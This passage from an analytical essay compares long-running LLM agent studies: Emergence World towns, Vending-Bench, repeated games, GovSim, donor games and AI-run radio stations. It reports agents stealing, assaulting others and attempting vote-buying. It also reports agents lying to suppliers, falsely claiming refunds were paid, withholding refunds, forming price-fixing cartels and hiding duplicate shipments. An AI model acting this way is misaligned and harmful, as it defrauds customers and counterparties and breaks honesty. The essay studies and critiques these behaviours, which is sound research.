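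The Claude town looks different from the others on crime and lawmaking, but one of its best-known figures may overstate how often its agents agreed. Of its votes, 98 per cent were in favour, which Akkil and colleagues describe as a rubber stamp. However, a proposal passes automatically once six agents besides the proposer support it, and the Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal. If voting closes at that point, up to three agents who opposed a proposal may never have voted on it. The Claude agents probably did agree more often than the Gemini agents, because the same rule applied in the Gemini town and between 55 and 85 per cent of votes there were in favour.

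The two accounts of the study conflict on Grok's approval rate. Akkil and colleagues put it in the same 55 to 85 per cent band when they announced the results in May, but their later paper describes a few proposals with high approval. The rate would mean little either way because there were so few proposals.

### Forty-six crimes a day

The Gemini town had nearly four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but it also lasted nearly four times as long:

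Gemini: 683 crimes / 15 days ≈ 46 a day

Grok: 183 crimes / 4 days ≈ 46 a day

Huxiu's article gives almost the same rates. On this measure, the two towns differ much more in survival than in crime. Readers would think Gemini far more criminal if they saw only the totals, but might think that of Grok if they saw only the extinction.

The close match is partly luck, since "about four days" is rounded. The Grok town's rate was 52 a day if it lasted three and a half days, or 41 a day if it lasted four and a half. Its agents were also dying during that time, so the rate per town understates the rate per living agent. Akkil and colleagues do not publish the times of death needed to correct for this.

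An average over fifteen days may also hide a change. It would be fairer to compare the towns at the same age, but the daily figures in the paper come from a different measure. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read every logged action and flagged anything that looked like a violation. Its flags include threats, failed attempts and diary entries about earlier crimes, as well as lies. The totals below are cumulative, by calendar date:

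| Date of the run | Claude | Gemini | Grok | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 14 | 51 | 0 |
| 2nd | 0 | 29 | 144 | 8 |
| 4th | 0 | 131 | 315 | 19 |
| 6th | 0 | 195 | 414 | 22 |
| 9th | 0 | 399 | – | – |
| 13th | 13 | 708 | – | – |
| 17th | 29 | 1,018 | – | – |

By the fourth date, the Grok town had 2.4 times as many flags as the Gemini town. Part of that gap comes from the classifier, which produced 2.3 flags per crime in the Grok town and 1.5 in the Gemini town. If those ratios held throughout each run, the Grok town had about 139 crimes by the fourth date and the Gemini town had about 88, a ratio of 1.6. The Gemini town reached the same average only because its rate rose later.

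The towns can be compared a third way, by violations as a share of all actions. Akkil and colleagues report violation rates of 5.3 per cent for Gemini and 4.6 per cent for Grok, and describe them as counts of explicit violation tools, but that description seems inconsistent with the other figures. If 683 crimes were 5.3 per cent of the Gemini agents' actions, those agents took about 12,900 actions. The same calculation gives about 4,000 for Grok, 500 for GPT-5-mini and 17,000 for the mixed town. Since the five towns logged 70,489 actions, the Claude town would have taken about 36,000, or 3,600 per agent, but the only Claude agent whose total appears in the paper took 1,826.

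The totals fit much better if the percentages are based on the classifier's flags. Gemini's agents then took about 19,000 actions, Grok's 9,000 and GPT-5-mini's 6,000, which leaves about 19,000 for Claude, or 1,900 per agent. On those totals, crimes were roughly 3.6 per cent of actions in the Gemini town and 2 per cent in the Grok town. The Grok agents would have matched Gemini's daily crime rate by taking more actions per day.

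So the Grok and Gemini towns had similar crime rates per day. Grok's town probably had more crime when the two are compared at the same age, and Gemini's probably had more per action. On all three measures, both had far more crime than Claude's town, which had none.

### No crimes, most lies

The Claude town had no crimes but the most verified deception, with 18 cases, all of the same kind. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it one, although the town's ledger showed that it still had some.

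Akkil and colleagues found these cases by checking the actions that the classifier had flagged as deception against records of payments, votes and other actions. In the Claude town, 29 flags yielded the 18 cases. The other 11 involved agents who spread false claims as part of declared experiments on how the town would respond, which Akkil and colleagues chose not to define as deception. In the Gemini town, only 5 of 16 flags proved to be deception, while 3 were wrong and 8 concerned claims that nobody could check. The classifier's errors included flagging truthful reports of thefts and fires as lies.

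The number 18 overstates how often the Claude agents decided to deceive. If one agent sends the same false plea to five others, it counts as five cases. Akkil and colleagues estimate that all 29 flags came from about six episodes. Claude's 18 cases in fifteen days come to 1.2 a day, and Grok's four in four days come to 1.0, so Claude's higher count comes mostly from its town lasting longer. Gemini, with five cases in fifteen days, had a much lower rate, but there could be more among its unverifiable claims. The classifier is also a Gemini model, and Akkil and colleagues warn that this may have made it miss some of the Gemini town's lies.

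It is doubtful that the agents knew lying was against the rules. Akkil and colleagues say the agents knew, but the prompt passages, tool descriptions and constitution they reproduce contain no ban on lying, and their definition of this indicator covers acts that break no explicit rule. The Claude agents may have kept closely to the written rules and been less careful about conduct the rules did not mention. Or agents who never steal may have more need to beg. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but either would make "safest" too simple a description.

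Grok's agents also tried to corrupt the town's politics, making about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Only one deal went through, in which two agents voted for each other's proposals and no money changed hands. An indicator that counts only completed acts can miss bad intentions that agents fail to carry out.

### How the agents died

An agent in Emergence World can die only by running out of energy or by a vote of the other agents. A punch can't kill it, so the 183 crimes in the Grok town did not directly wipe out the population.

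Crime could still have killed agents indirectly. A thief takes all of a victim's credits, up to ten, and the victim needs credits to recharge. A fire closes a building for four hours. But the Gemini agents committed crimes at a similar daily rate and all ten survived, so crime at that rate is not enough to cause extinction. The Gemini agents must have either kept up with recharging better than the Grok agents did or committed crimes that interfered with it less.

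One case points to poor upkeep. An agent named Mira in the Grok town kept announcing that its energy was at zero and that it was dying, and asked for one credit. The game's own record showed that it held about 15 credits. Akkil and colleagues treat this as deception, and it probably was, but Mira also never used the credits to recharge. *What No Benchmark Can Measure*, an outside account of the project, adds that agents die only after 48 hours without energy.<br>

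If *What No Benchmark Can Measure* is right, every Grok agent that starved had hit zero by about the end of the second day.

The GPT-5-mini agents, who committed almost no crimes, also died for lack of energy. They seem to have taken about 6,000 actions before dying, but they shared only a fifth of the standard tools, declared almost no relationships, and cast no votes on the proposals some of them had made. This looks more like difficulty managing life in the town than indifference to death. The prompt described what would happen at zero energy and how to prevent it, and a more capable agent with the same inclinations might have acted on that information.

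If so, the town's two crimes are weak evidence of a peaceful disposition. The classifier flagged 23 actions there, none for deception. The flagged actions that were not completed crimes could be threats, mentions of crimes or failed attempts, and agents that fail at recharging may also fail at theft. Rerunning the town with automatic recharging could show what the agents do when they don't have to look after themselves, though the town would then be a different environment.

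Extinction also cut the Grok town's record short by eleven of the fifteen days, so nobody knows whether violence there would have risen, levelled off or given way to laws. Cumulative counts, such as posts, articles or buildings visited, favour the towns that survived. Daily rates remove some of this advantage, though they can't show what the agents would have done in the missing days. The Grok agents published about 4.5 posts a day and the Claude agents about 17, so lifespan alone doesn't explain the difference in posts.

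### Different from the first day

Much of the contrast between the Claude and Grok towns appeared on the first simulated day. In the Claude town, agents proposed and passed twelve measures that day. In the Grok town, the intelligence specialist punched the conflict mediator within hours of the start, the mediator punched back, and five agents had committed violations by the end of the day.

The same characters pursued similar aims by different means under different models. Flora, the resource strategist, has instructions to make inaction expensive. In the Claude town, Flora proposed a tax on inactive agents, and six others voted for it. In the Grok town, Flora threatened Anchor, the mediator, over "stagnant pitches" and stole Anchor's credits five minutes later. In Anchor's role description, complacency is the enemy. Claude's Anchor proposed that all public research claims be testable, while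 Grok's Anchor threw a punch and spoke of knocking the complacency out. These are selected excerpts, but they suggest that both models followed their roles in different ways.

The violence in the Grok town began on the first evening, so its main cause can't be the one reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. According to that article, the researchers believe the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct traits.

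The Gemini town is a better candidate for drift. Its flags averaged 37 a day over the first eight dates and 80 a day over the last nine. But Akkil and colleagues describe its cumulative count of actual crimes as nearly a straight line, which means a nearly constant daily rate and little or no drift in that behaviour. Both measures could be right if the agents committed crimes at a steady pace but wrote about them more and more. The daily crime counts would settle this, but the paper gives them only as a curve.

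In the Claude town, the classifier flagged nothing for nine dates and then flagged 29 acts of deception over the last eight. This town, which has a reputation for stability, may have changed in a way that a one-week test would have missed. But the 29 acts make up only about six episodes, too few to be sure of a trend, and the classifier could have missed earlier lies because failed calls kept it from reading up to 200 of the town's actions.

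Akkil and colleagues argue that small differences on the first day grew into large ones by the second week, and that the outcome was essentially fixed within the first week. The published figures give only limited support to either claim. Claude and Grok already differed greatly on the first day, and two of the four single-model towns were extinct within a week, so the outcomes of those two had to be fixed by then.

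Small differences between models could plausibly grow as behaviour spreads from agent to agent. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil says that an agent who receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that each crime leads on average to r further crimes, where r is less than 1. One initial crime then produces 1/(1 − r) crimes in total, which is 5 when r = 0.8 and 20 when r = 0.95. Two models that differ only slightly in how readily they retaliate could therefore produce very different towns. Such cascades are another reason to count each town as a single observation.

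### How far the results generalise

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and published one representative run per town. They report that the numbers varied between runs but that the overall character of each town stayed the same. This is evidence that the outcomes recur, because they could not have written it if a Grok town had stayed peaceful for fifteen days in one of the repeats. But they do not say how many runs there were, how they chose the representative ones, or how much the numbers varied, so nobody can tell whether the similar crime rates of Gemini and Grok, or Claude's lead in deception, would appear again in a second run.

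Whether repeat runs show "the same overall character" also depends on who judges them. The researchers labeled the five towns themselves, using a rubric with five categories, and gave each town a different label. The rubric defines collapse as the loss of more than half the agents before the end. By that definition the GPT-5-mini town collapsed, yet the researchers labeled it "dysfunction without governance", a category that requires an intact population. Researchers who can apply a rubric this loosely can more easily judge repeat runs to be alike. They plan to have a language model apply the rubric and to report how often its labels agree with theirs.

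The indicators also seem to have changed. Akkil and colleagues listed nine in their online repository and counted threats towards the crime indicator. The paper adds deception and the creation of new tools, for a total of eleven, and leaves threats out of the crime count. There may be good reasons for these changes, and the deception indicator is one of the most informative in the study. But measures chosen after a run can make differences between models look sharper than they would on a fresh run.

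Akkil and colleagues say the study doesn't rank models or make causal claims about them. They tested only one version per developer, so the effects of version and family can't be separated. They describe the four models as matched by cost tier, with "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" variants chosen to save money. But Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, above its Haiku models, so some of the Claude town's success may reflect a more capable model. The Grok version's lack of a reasoning stage could also have hurt its agents' upkeep.

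All the towns also used the same ten characters, and the copies of Qwen described earlier drifted differently in different scenarios. The models might differ less, or rank in a different order, in a town without an intelligence specialist ordered to take what it can, or without the suggestion that punching restores influence.

Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. The paper announces the release of logs with every vote, proposal and tool call, but in June 2026 the repository still listed the tool-call data as "coming soon", though it offered replays of all five towns. With the logs, researchers could answer several of the open questions without a new experiment, including when each agent died, how often it tried to recharge, and how many crimes took place each day.

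Akkil and colleagues planned a second season with new versions from the same families: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4. In Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), the company's chief executive said it began on 29 June 2026 with the same characters and roles. It also included models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The organisers added unexpected "black swan events", so a difference between the two Grok towns could come from the new version or from the new events. Rerunning the first season's models under the new conditions would separate the two effects.

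No results from that season and no independent rerun of the first appear to have come out by early December 2026. *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026), published in late November, still gives only the first season's figures.

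## Simulated businesses and repeated economic games

Simulated economies are easier to repeat than simulated towns. Many need only one or a few agents, and a program records every payment or catch, so no classifier has to judge what happened. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the fees for one simulated year of business at $104 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so six runs of Opus 5.5 would cost less than $3,000.

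Money and harvests also give researchers a number for every day or month of a run, which they need to measure drift. These environments are less open than a town because the agent has a stated goal and a score, though it can pursue the goal in many ways, including dishonest ones.

### A year of running a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine in San Francisco. According to the prompt, the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". It looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails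 to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

These were some of the scores in late September 2026, each an average of five runs:

| Model | Average final balance | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |
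| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | ± $1,084 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | ± $1,346 |

How reliable these gaps are depends on what the spread measures. If it is the standard deviation of the five runs, GPT-6 Astra's lead of $4,333 over Opus 5 is about four times the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages. If it is the uncertainty in each average, the lead is less than twice the uncertainty in the difference. Below the top row, the gaps between neighbouring rows are doubtful either way. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, less than Opus 5, but that gap is only about one and a half times its uncertainty if the spread is a standard deviation and Opus 5.5's runs varied as much as Opus 5's.

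The balance mainly measures capability, and it varies greatly within families. Recent Claude versions scored from $5,422 (Fable 5.1) to $11,182, and recent GPT versions from $7,343 (GPT-5.6 Terra) to $15,515. Grok 4.3 scored $35, and Grok 4.7 scored $10,537. An average of $8,000 or $10,000 could therefore come from any of the three families. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so all three families have plenty of room to improve.

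A rising balance does not show drift either, because an agent that made a steady $29 a day would end the year with about as much as Opus 5 without changing its behaviour. A change in behaviour would bend the curve, but so would a hot summer or the loss of a good supplier. Measuring drift would require tracking the agent's own decisions, such as what it charges, what it orders and how often it checks its stock.

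The benchmark's first version, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), did find such a change, with performance often deteriorating over long runs even though each sub-task was simple. Results varied widely between runs of the same model, and in some runs the model's behavior became erratic. The best models no longer show this decline. Andon Labs reports that they tend to use their tools at a consistent rate all year.

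A model can do worse because of how it interacts with its scaffold. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus models and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. The model did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". At "Max", it had used about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled its context and forced the scaffold to summarise its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgot more as a result. If so, how well the same weights ran the business and avoided fraud depended on how long the agent kept the record of its past dealings.

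### Lies, refunds and cartels

The transcripts contain details that can't be seen from the balance, such as how an agent treats suppliers, customers and competitors. Competitors appear in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, but each is scored separately. Customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, so agents have an incentive to agree on prices.

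Models often misremember prices, so counting lies requires a rule for telling them from mistakes. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. One Opus 5.5 agent multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the agent's previous distributor had charged these lower prices. It also said that this distributor had supplied it for months, when it had been about three weeks.

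Andon Labs has published accounts of so many Claude versions that one can follow the family over most of 2026. The versions below are in order of release:

| Version | To suppliers | Refunds to customers | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Lied | Lied about paying them | Formed cartels |
| Opus 4.8 | No lies found | No lies found | Joined some, less often |
| Fable 5 | Lied | Reasoned that it could skip one | Started cartels |
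| Opus 5 | Invented rival quotes | Paid almost none | Took part in all six arena games |
| Opus 5.5 | Invented rival quotes | Refused them | None in four arena games |

Lying to suppliers appears in every row except the one for Opus 4.8. The press also covered the early cases. The article *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* mentions a customer who was falsely told that a refund had gone through. Opus 4.8 came out less than two weeks before Fable 5, which lied again. The behavior can therefore disappear in one version and return in the next, and anyone who tested only Opus 4.8 would have described the family wrongly.

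Price agreements vary more. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two versions had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this big would still arise about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but its rate of coordination per email was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

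The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is much harder to attribute to chance. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5 in none of its four. If the ten games had been interchangeable, the probability of this split would have been 1 in 210. The two models faced different opponents, which may explain part of the change because a cartel needs a willing partner. It can't explain all of it, because Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

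For a long time, GPT models were Andon Labs' example of success without misconduct. The prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real, and GPT-6 Astra never lied. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Astra and Sol belong to the same generation of the same family, and both made a lot of money, so neither family nor capability explains the difference. However, five clean runs do not show that a model never lies, because a model that lied in 40 per cent of its runs would still produce five clean ones about 8 per cent of the time.

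On refunds, the two families differed widely in at least one set of games. Over six arena games, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in total while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). That was about $109 a game, a small sum next to a typical balance. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. (TechRepublic attaches the record of $11,182 to the competitive games, but on Andon Labs' leaderboard it is the average for agents working alone.)

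Grok 4.7 fits neither pattern. It lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. Such a note could contribute to the kind of memory loop described in the first section.

It is less clear whether conduct changes during the year. An Opus 5.5 agent quoted false prices to a supplier on day 6 of one run, and an agent in another run did so on day 200. The early case shows that the model can lie without months of commercial pressure, but isolated dates can't show whether lies became more common. Measuring that would require the number of lies per negotiation in each month.

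Two anecdotes do look like drift. In one run, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later proposed it, calling it market stabilisation. TechRepublic describes a similar change in Opus 5, which recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and later moved towards it anyway. The environment may encourage this, because every complaint to management in those games received the same automatic reply and led to no action. An agent that keeps a record of its dealings accumulates evidence that nobody enforces the rules, and Opus 5 did reason that ignoring refund requests carried no clear penalty.

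The agents' awareness of the simulation makes it harder to predict what they would do in a real shop. Fable 5 justified not paying a refund by saying that the customer was simulated. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, Andon Labs writes, it seemed to be trying to avoid consequences rather than objecting on principle, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. Two versions can therefore behave equally well in one environment but differently in another because their reasons differ.

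Newer benchmarks have extended the idea to online shops and supermarkets. *AutoVend* (2026) lists half a dozen of them and notes that they mainly score the total economic outcome, which gives researchers little information about why an agent succeeded or failed. Some now trace gains and losses to particular actions. Researchers could use the same records to check whether those actions changed over a run, which they can't tell from the total alone.

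### Cooperation rates that move while the strategy stays put

Repeated games are much simpler than a business, so they make it easier to separate a change in strategy from a change in circumstances. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Over many rounds, a player can reward the other's cooperation and punish defection.

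In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in evolutionary tournaments of this game, where successful strategies become more common in later stages. Their opponents included well-known fixed strategies such as Tit-for-Tat, which copies the other player's last move, and Grim Trigger, which never cooperates again after one defection. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which badly hurt their results among hostile opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these patterns "strategic fingerprints" and describe them as persistent.

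Such a fingerprint consists of conditional rates, meaning how often a model cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. Take an invented model that cooperates 90 per cent of the time after its opponent has cooperated and 30 per cent of the time after its opponent has defected. Its overall rate depends on whom it meets:

Opponent cooperates in 80% of rounds: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

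Opponent cooperates in 20% of rounds: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%

If defectors became more common during a tournament, the model's cooperation would fall from 78 to 42 per cent although it followed exactly the same rule throughout. The rate can even move without any change of opponent. When two copies of this model play each other, the chance p of cooperation follows

p(next round) = 0.3 + 0.6 × p(this round)

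If both players cooperate in the first round, the cooperation rate falls from 100 per cent to 90, then 84, then about 80, and settles at 75.

Overall cooperation has drifted in both cases, but the model's way of responding has not. If it had, the 90 per cent would have become, say, 70 per cent later in the match after the same history of moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe persistent fingerprints, which are evidence of a stable strategy. They also analysed nearly 32,000 written explanations and found that the models reasoned about the opponent's likely strategy and how long the game would last. A model that considers the time left may defect more towards the end for that reason alone, so a comparison of early and late rounds would need to hold the expected length of the game constant.

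### The shared lake

A group that shares a limited resource faces a similar dilemma with more players. Piatti and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, a simulation of a fishery, a pasture and a pollution problem. In the set-up described in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), five agents, each with its own instance of the same model, try to gain as much as they can without exhausting the resource. Each month they decide how much to take and then talk. A run lasts up to twelve months and ends early if the resource collapses. All but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and the highest survival rate was below 54 per cent.

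Agents can cause a collapse that looks like a society in decline without changing their behavior. Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents leave each month doubles by the next, up to a limit of 100. Five agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If they each try to take 12 tons every month instead, the stock falls to 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, when they empty the lake because 40 tons is less than the 60 they want.

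Most failures in GovSim seem to be errors of foresight. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes them mostly to an inability to reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much, and cites later work in which agents that explicitly considered the future managed the resource better. A model that over-harvests from the first month because it can't work out those consequences is planning poorly rather than drifting, and it may not be greedy.

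Follow-up studies often use several runs per model, but the usual measures describe each run as a whole. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B with five complete runs in each condition. It took its five measures from the original GovSim: survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-use. None of them shows whether agents became more or less restrained during a run. Each month's catch as a share of the sustainable catch would be a better measure of drift, because it would stay comparable as the stock changed.

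Long survival doesn't necessarily mean more cooperation either. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), the prompt made agents either altruistic or selfish. When resources were plentiful, smaller models often survived longer as selfish agents, because altruistic ones sometimes harvested too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1 survived significantly longer than every other model, but survival depends both on restraint and on harvesting enough to eat.

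Cooperation also depends on the surroundings, and even the wording of the prompt can shift cooperation rates. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites studies in which a group's results varied with how norms formed and how power was distributed. Drawing on earlier work, it argues that tests should specify the environment rather than treat cooperation as a stable property of a model. It also cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to more cooperation, so a lack of foresight can't be the only obstacle.

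### Generosity over ten generations

The clearest evidence that model families drift in different directions comes from a donor game played over generations of agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave each agent 10 units of a resource and paired agents at random. One agent in each pair decided how much to give up, and the other received twice that amount. If the donor gave up 5 units, the recipient gained 10, so the group's total rose by 5.

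In these games, the recipient usually has no chance to repay the donor. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies a version where no pair meets twice, and explains that self-interested agents will then give only if others reward a good reputation. Vallinder and Hughes therefore told donors how the recipient had behaved before.

After each generation, the half of the agents with the most resources survived. New agents replaced the others and wrote their own strategies after reading advice from the survivors. Vallinder and Hughes ran the game twice per generation so that every agent was the recipient in the final round once. Otherwise some agents would have survived only because they received the last gift and never had to give again.

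Over ten generations, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and populations of GPT-4o became less cooperative. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable increase. All the weights were fixed, and the models differed in both their starting level of cooperation and how it changed across generations. Vallinder and Hughes also saw variation between random seeds for each model, so a single run could have been misleading about how much a population's cooperation changes.

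What causes the movement is less certain, because two processes operate at once. Let m be the average share that agents give in one generation, s the average among the survivors, and n the average among the newcomers. Survivors and newcomers each make up half of the next generation, so if survivors keep their strategies, the average changes by

(s + n)/2 − m = (s − m) + (n − s)/2

The term (s − m) is the effect of selection, and it is negative if stingy agents do better. The term (n − s)/2 is the effect of rewriting, and it is positive if the model tends to write strategies more generous than those of the agents who advised it, a tendency known as mutation bias. In a made-up population with an average of 40 per cent, survivors might average 36 and newcomers 52. Selection then lowers average generosity by 4 points and rewriting raises it by 8, so the average rises to 44. An observer who saw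 only the averages might wrongly conclude that generous agents did better.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out mutation bias, and its own experiment includes a neutral condition without selection. If survivors are a random half of the population, s is about equal to m, and any steady movement must come from rewriting. That movement would reflect a tendency of the model itself, like the small biases that add up when a text is copied repeatedly. Agents in the market experiment also aren't told its rules, so they can't plan around selection, which makes it a different test from the donor game.

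Either process counts as drift. But the donor game experiment included only one model version per developer, all from 2024, so its results can't show that Claude or GPT as a family drifts in a particular direction. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, while GPT-4o populations became less generous in the donor game, which is a reason to doubt that the GPT family does. These results don't contradict each other, because the games used different rules and model versions, but "cooperative" would be a poor description of the GPT family.

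Among these economic studies, the donor game provides the strongest evidence of drift in different directions. The deterioration in the original Vending-Bench was also drift, but towards generally worse performance. The Claude agents that rejected price fixing and later took it up may also have drifted, which monthly counts over repeated runs could test. The final balances, collapsed fisheries and strategic fingerprints can all arise from agents whose way of acting never changes.

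## Long-running agents in the real world

Andon Labs also puts agents in charge of real businesses, which have human customers and can't be restarted like a simulation. Its past projects include a shop, a café and several vending machines. In December 2025 it launched four radio stations under the name Andon FM, each run by a different company's model. Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) covers their first five months.

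Each station began with the same prompt and $20, enough for a few songs. The prompt told the agent to develop its own radio personality and turn a profit, and added, "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever." The agents buy music, plan the schedule, talk between songs, answer listeners' calls and posts, search the web for news and keep track of their money. When the $20 ran out, they had to find income, and the Gemini agent sold a startup a month of advertising for $45.

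The stations started alike, but their surroundings soon differed because each had its own callers and each agent chose what to read online. The prompt also included an instruction to have a personality, so some of the difference between stations comes from agents following that instruction. It did not specify what kind of personality, or whether the agent should keep it.

### Four paths on air

Gemini 3 Pro opened the Gemini station on 10 December. In its first week, it introduced "Here Comes the Sun" with the story of George Harrison writing it in Eric Clapton's garden. After about 96 hours, it was running short of material and had begun recounting mass tragedies, each paired with an ironic song. After describing a cyclone that killed an estimated 500,000 people, it played "Timber", and its reasoning shows it picked the song for the line "It's going down".

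Gemini 3 Flash took over on 17 December, and business jargon gradually appeared in the commentary. The agent first used the phrase "Stay in the manifest" on 6 January. It was using it 80 times a day by 10 January and 229 times a day by 14 January, or about once every six minutes. The phrase became a sign-off, which limited how often the agent could use it. For 84 days from about the start of February, roughly 99 per cent of the station's commentary sessions followed one template, with the same paragraph structure, the same jargon and one of eight show names chosen by the time of day.

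The change from warm host to jargon coincided with a change of weights, so it may not be drift. The rise of the catchphrase is a better example of drift because it happened entirely under Gemini 3 Flash. It also followed the pattern one would expect from a feedback loop that reaches a ceiling.

Grok's agent also fell into repetition. The GPT agent stayed restrained throughout, averaging 1.3 political mentions a day on a 24-hour station. Claude Haiku 4.5 began with devotional language and moved to activist language after it seized on a news story. Claude Opus 4's conversations with itself went in the opposite direction, ending in spiritual talk.

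Andon Labs thinks the choice of news story was probably arbitrary. If so, a second Claude station might have become just as fervent about something else, and comparing the two by subject would have shown no repeatable drift. Similarly, a second Gemini station would be unlikely to choose the phrase "Stay in the manifest", but it might well repeat some other phrase all day. It therefore helps to measure the form of drift separately from its content, for example by tracking the share of airtime that goes to the most common subject, whatever that subject is.

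It is unknown whether even the form would repeat, because each family had only one station. The GPT agent could search the same web during the same months, so the news alone doesn't explain why the Claude station became political.

### New weights, old history

Andon Labs replaced the models on its stations as newer versions came out, but kept each station's history. This created a rough natural experiment. A new model would carry on as before if behaviour depended only on the accumulated text, or act as though the station had just opened if behaviour depended only on the weights.

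| New model | What it inherited | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | Repetitive phrases | Carried them on |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 days of one template | Left the template within days |
| Grok 4.3 | A history full of talk | Nearly stopped speaking |

Grok 4.20 seems to have picked up those phrases from the station's history, but it might have favoured them anyway, since a closely related earlier version of Grok wrote them. To find out, Andon Labs would have to start a Grok 4.20 station with no history and see whether similar phrases appeared.

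Gemini 3.1 Pro is more informative because the history it received was extremely one-sided. The same text that accompanied months of near-identical commentary from Gemini 3 Flash did not keep its successor repeating that commentary for even a few weeks, so the repetition must have depended partly on Flash's weights or on something else that changed at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro may still have been developing a repetitive pattern of its own. It went on air on 30 April, 13 days before Andon Labs published its account, whereas Gemini 3 Flash had taken 20 days to produce its catchphrase and about seven weeks to settle on its template.

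Grok 4.3's near-silence can't be an imitation of the history. The new version may be disposed to say little, or it may have had trouble with the scaffold. Andon Labs also changed the stations' tools and scaffold partway through the project, which weakens any before-and-after comparison.

With those reservations, the swaps suggest that weights and history both matter, in proportions that may depend on the model. In Szeider's side experiment, too, other models' histories influenced Grok 4 far more than GPT-5. Grok 4.20 readily took up old phrases, which would fit this pattern, though it is a different version doing a different thing. Every swap also stayed within one family. Giving the Gemini station's archive to Claude or GPT would reveal more about differences between families, but nobody seems to have done this yet.

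### The AI Village

The longest record of agents in the real world comes from the AI Village, which the charity Sage has run since 1 April 2025 through its publication AI Digest. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day. By the time Kozobarich wrote *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it had 27 working eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, an email account and a place in a group chat. The organisers set a new shared goal every week or so, such as raising money for charity or holding a chess tournament, and sometimes let the agents choose their own.

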